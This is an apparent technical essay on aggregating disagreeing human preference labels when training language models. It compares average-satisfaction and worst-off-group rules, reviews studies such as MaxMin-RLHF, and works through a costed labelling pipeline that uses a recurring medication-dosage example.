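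Keeping the spread in the reward doesn't help if the final training step discards it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that a reward model can have good aggregation properties while the language model trained on it doesn't. For example, a model trained to maximise the mean score may give everyone the answer that 60% prefer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three alternatives: showing users a range of reasonable answers, letting them steer the model towards a perspective, or matching the mix of answers to the mix of views in a population. Matching the mix would be dangerous for the original dosage labels, because two of the three raters chose A and so two thirds of patients would receive the wrong dose.

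### Average satisfaction or the worst-off group

If one model has to serve everyone, the developer needs a rule for trading one group's satisfaction against another's. Let F_u be the expected reward of group u and η_u its share of the population. Two common rules choose the model that achieves

average satisfaction: max Σ η_u·F_u

worst-off group: max (min F_u)

usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Suppose 80% of patients want blunt answers, 20% want gentle ones, and three answers all give the correct dose.

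| Answer | Satisfaction of the 80% | Satisfaction of the 20% | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6 |
| Gentle | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 2 |

The average favours the blunt answer, and the worst-off rule favours the mixed one. The average can leave a small group with nothing, while the worst-off rule can make most people much worse off to give a few a small gain.

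*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for applying the worst-off rule. It assigns each rater to the group whose reward model best predicts their choices, retrains each group's model on its members' choices, and repeats both steps. The language model is then trained on whichever group currently has the lowest reward. GPT-4 simulated the raters. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model correctly predicted 70% of one group's choices and 67% of the other's. When the second group was ten times larger, accuracy fell to 42% for the first group, worse than guessing, and rose to 72% for the second. On the same two groups, the model trained with the worst-off method beat the original model 57.5% and 60.0% of the time, compared with 55.1% and 45.1% for a model trained with the single reward from the unequal data. This comparison used only 50 prompts,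 and simulated raters have tidier preferences than people.

Both rules need information that pairwise choices don't supply. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so adding ten points to all of one group's scores could stop that group from being the worst off. The developer has to choose a common zero, such as each group's satisfaction with the original model. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank responses by average satisfaction from choices alone. Numerical scores make this possible if raters use the scale in the same way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that finding the model with the highest average satisfaction may require knowing which rater, or which type of rater, gave each label.

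The worst-off rule also makes a competence gap more dangerous. If one group learned an outdated dosing table, it will be the least satisfied whenever the model gives the correct dose, so training will move the model towards the wrong dose.

### Splitting the question

A developer can separate facts from priorities when collecting the labels:

1. Specialists score each response on qualities they can check, such as whether the dose is right. Patients score how reassuring it is.
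2. A representative panel sees pairs of responses together with these findings, and each member chooses one.
3. The developer works out the weights that best explain the panel's choices and applies them to new responses.

For the third step, the probability that a panel member chooses A is σ(Σ w·b), where w is the weight the member gives each quality, b is A's advantage on that quality, and σ is the Bradley-Terry curve. Liu and colleagues show that fitting such a model is ordinary logistic regression. Choices are a better guide to the weights than people's stated weights, since experts' accounts of their criteria have been unreliable.

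After splitting the question, the developer still has to choose a rule for combining the scores. Suppose 40% of a panel weight accuracy and reassurance at 0.9 and 0.1, and 60% weight them at 0.4 and 0.6. In the dosage example, their scores for A are −0.8 and +0.2 respectively. Most of the panel prefer A, but the average score is −0.2, which favours B. Adding up weighted scores also allows enough reassurance to make up for a lethal dose, so the developer should reject dangerous responses before applying the weights.

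*Chain of Alignment* (2024) comes close to this design. It began with objectives that had nearly unanimous public support, and mental health experts wrote rules for achieving them. Scores based on the rules had a correlation of 0.841 with human experts' ratings. This is good evidence that rules can reproduce expert judgment, but it doesn't show what happens when the public is divided over the objectives. *HD-Eval* (2024) also scores criteria separately, but it learns their weights from experts' overall scores, so a developer who copied that step would let the experts decide the priorities too.

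### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Forced choices can make raters seem more opposed than they are. Chua and colleagues let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three responses independently, with three people judging each prompt. For 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority, so picking only one would discard a response that most raters accepted.

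The 79% figure is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than the participants' written reasons. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each person had accepted each response at random with that probability, about 81% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. In their written reasons, participants often gave a coherent practical or cultural case for the discarded answer. A developer can collect similar evidence with little extra effort by adding the question "Is this response acceptable?" to each comparison.

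Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested how the treatment of disagreement among raters changes a trained model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate 1,761 chatbot responses, then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings under five rules for handling disagreement.

| Rule for combining ratings | Change in toxicity |
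|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use the first rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but averaging did about as well as keeping every rating, even though it also reduces each response to one label. Keeping every rating leaves the developer with 5,475 ratings, while requiring raters to agree leaves only about 260 responses. That difference could explain much of the poor result for unanimous cases. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a model represents minorities better. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic text than models trained on men's, which is the clearest evidence that the choice of raters matters.

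Using AI to predict which pairs will divide people may not work well. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. The R1 series is based on training with verifiable rewards, which uses problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. On items that strongly divided people, the reasoning models predicted the split better in only 9 of 50 matched comparisons. Results on randomly chosen items were mixed.

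The paired models differ in more than one training step, so the study doesn't prove that verifiable rewards caused the gap, and newer models may do better. In a review of 40 examples, the reasoning models' output usually treated the guidelines as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while the chat models' output took people's different backgrounds into account, which may explain the gap. Small models trained on thousands of human labels beat the best large model on four of the five sets of divisive items, so a developer would benefit from collecting several human labels for at least part of the data.

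### A batch of 1,000 comparisons

In this invented example, a developer has 1,000 pairs of medical answers and 30 lay raters, who earn $0.50 per label. A nurse charges $6 to check a pair and write a neutral note about it, and a pharmacist charges $10.

| Step | Pairs | Work | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labels | 1,000 | 3 raters per pair | $1,500 | 650 unanimous, 350 disputed |
| Repeat ratings | 350 | 1,050 second ratings, 170 third ratings where a rater changed their mind | $610 | 100 resolved, 250 left |
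| Known-answer items | – | 20 items for each rater | $300 | 150 disputes are on subjects where raters often fail |
| Information test | 150 | 150 notes, 450 new labels, 150 control labels | $1,200 | 90 resolved, 160 left in all |
| Clearer question | 160 | 480 new labels | $240 | 40 resolved, 120 left |
| Routing | 20 | Pharmacist checks facts the nurse couldn't settle | $200 | 15 resolved, 5 set aside as unproven |
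| Representative panel | 100 | 30 members per pair, with the specialists' notes | $1,500 | Developer keeps the split |
| Audit | 50 of the 650 | Nurse checks unanimous pairs | $300 | 2 shared mistakes |

The total is $5,850, almost four times the cost of a simple majority vote. A pair like the dosage example would go through nearly every step and end with the panel.

The repeat ratings correct few labels, because when one of three raters slips, the other two still outvote them. They are worth paying for mainly because they keep 100 pairs out of the information test, which costs $8 a pair. In that test's control group, 3 of 50 pairs became unanimous without useful information, so about 9 of the 90 resolved pairs would probably have become unanimous anyway. Suppose that in 60 of the 90, two of the three raters had originally missed the error. A majority vote would have trained the model on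 the wrong answer for those 60 pairs, and the test corrected them for $20 each.

The audit matters because every other step covers only disputes. Two mistakes in 50 pairs suggest about 26 among the 650, though the real number could be anywhere from 3 to nearly 90. The developer could find more by checking the unanimous pairs on subjects where raters failed the known-answer items.

Paying the nurse to label all 1,000 pairs would cost $6,000, about the same as the full process, but the nurse's priorities would then decide the 100 disputes over values. The developer could save more by reusing the panel's weights, since a batch of new answers needs new fact-checks but not necessarily a new panel. *MPO* (2025) describes training methods that use several reward models as unstable and computationally demanding. A majority vote may be good enough for low-stakes questions of style, while the full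 process is easier to justify for answers that could injure someone.

### Raters who misreport

A rater who knows how the pipeline combines labels may give false ones to gain influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count, the voting rule that ordinary reward modelling implicitly uses, gives raters an incentive to do this. Suppose three raters rank three answers B, A, C and two rank them A, B, C. With two points for first place and one for second, B beats A 8 to 7. If the two raters pretend that B is worse than C, B's total falls to 6 and A wins.

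Known-answer items can't detect this, because the two raters are lying about a preference. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a method strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. A simple example is taking the median of the panel's weights on accuracy. If five members' weights are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the member at 0.6 could raise the mean from 0.54 to 0.62 by claiming a weight of 1, but the median would stay at 0.5. This protection works for a single trade-off between two qualities, and the median ignores how strongly people feel.

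Freelancers paid by the label may have little reason to care which answer wins. The danger is greater when raters know they are setting policy for a widely used model, or when an organised group can join the panel. Selecting raters at random makes it harder for such a group to join.

### Who decides what counts as a fact?

Calling a question factual gives specialists power over it, so people may dispute the classification. Calling something "safe" combines a medical judgment with a view on acceptable risk, and people can dispute even a date, such as that of Malaysia's independence.

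*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that equal weighting works better for judgments about people's own immediate welfare than for judgments that also involve legal and moral considerations. A developer therefore has to know what a label is about before choosing whose labels count. The raters can't make that choice by voting, because the result would depend on whose votes counted.

Asking narrower questions removes some of the dispute. Specialists can report the maximum recommended dose and the rate of side effects above it, and let the panel decide what counts as "safe". The developer can publish which questions went to specialists and let raters challenge those choices with evidence. If specialists from different backgrounds still disagree after seeing the same evidence, the model should tell users that the question is unsettled.

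Some people will reject the specialists' answer whatever the evidence, and a developer who gives in to these people on the dose puts patients at risk. But treating too many questions as factual lets specialists overrule patients' priorities. When it's unclear whether a disagreement is about facts or values, the developer can train the model to state the specialists' finding and leave the choice to the user. In the dosage example, the chatbot would give the correct dose and ask how much detail the patient wants about the risks.
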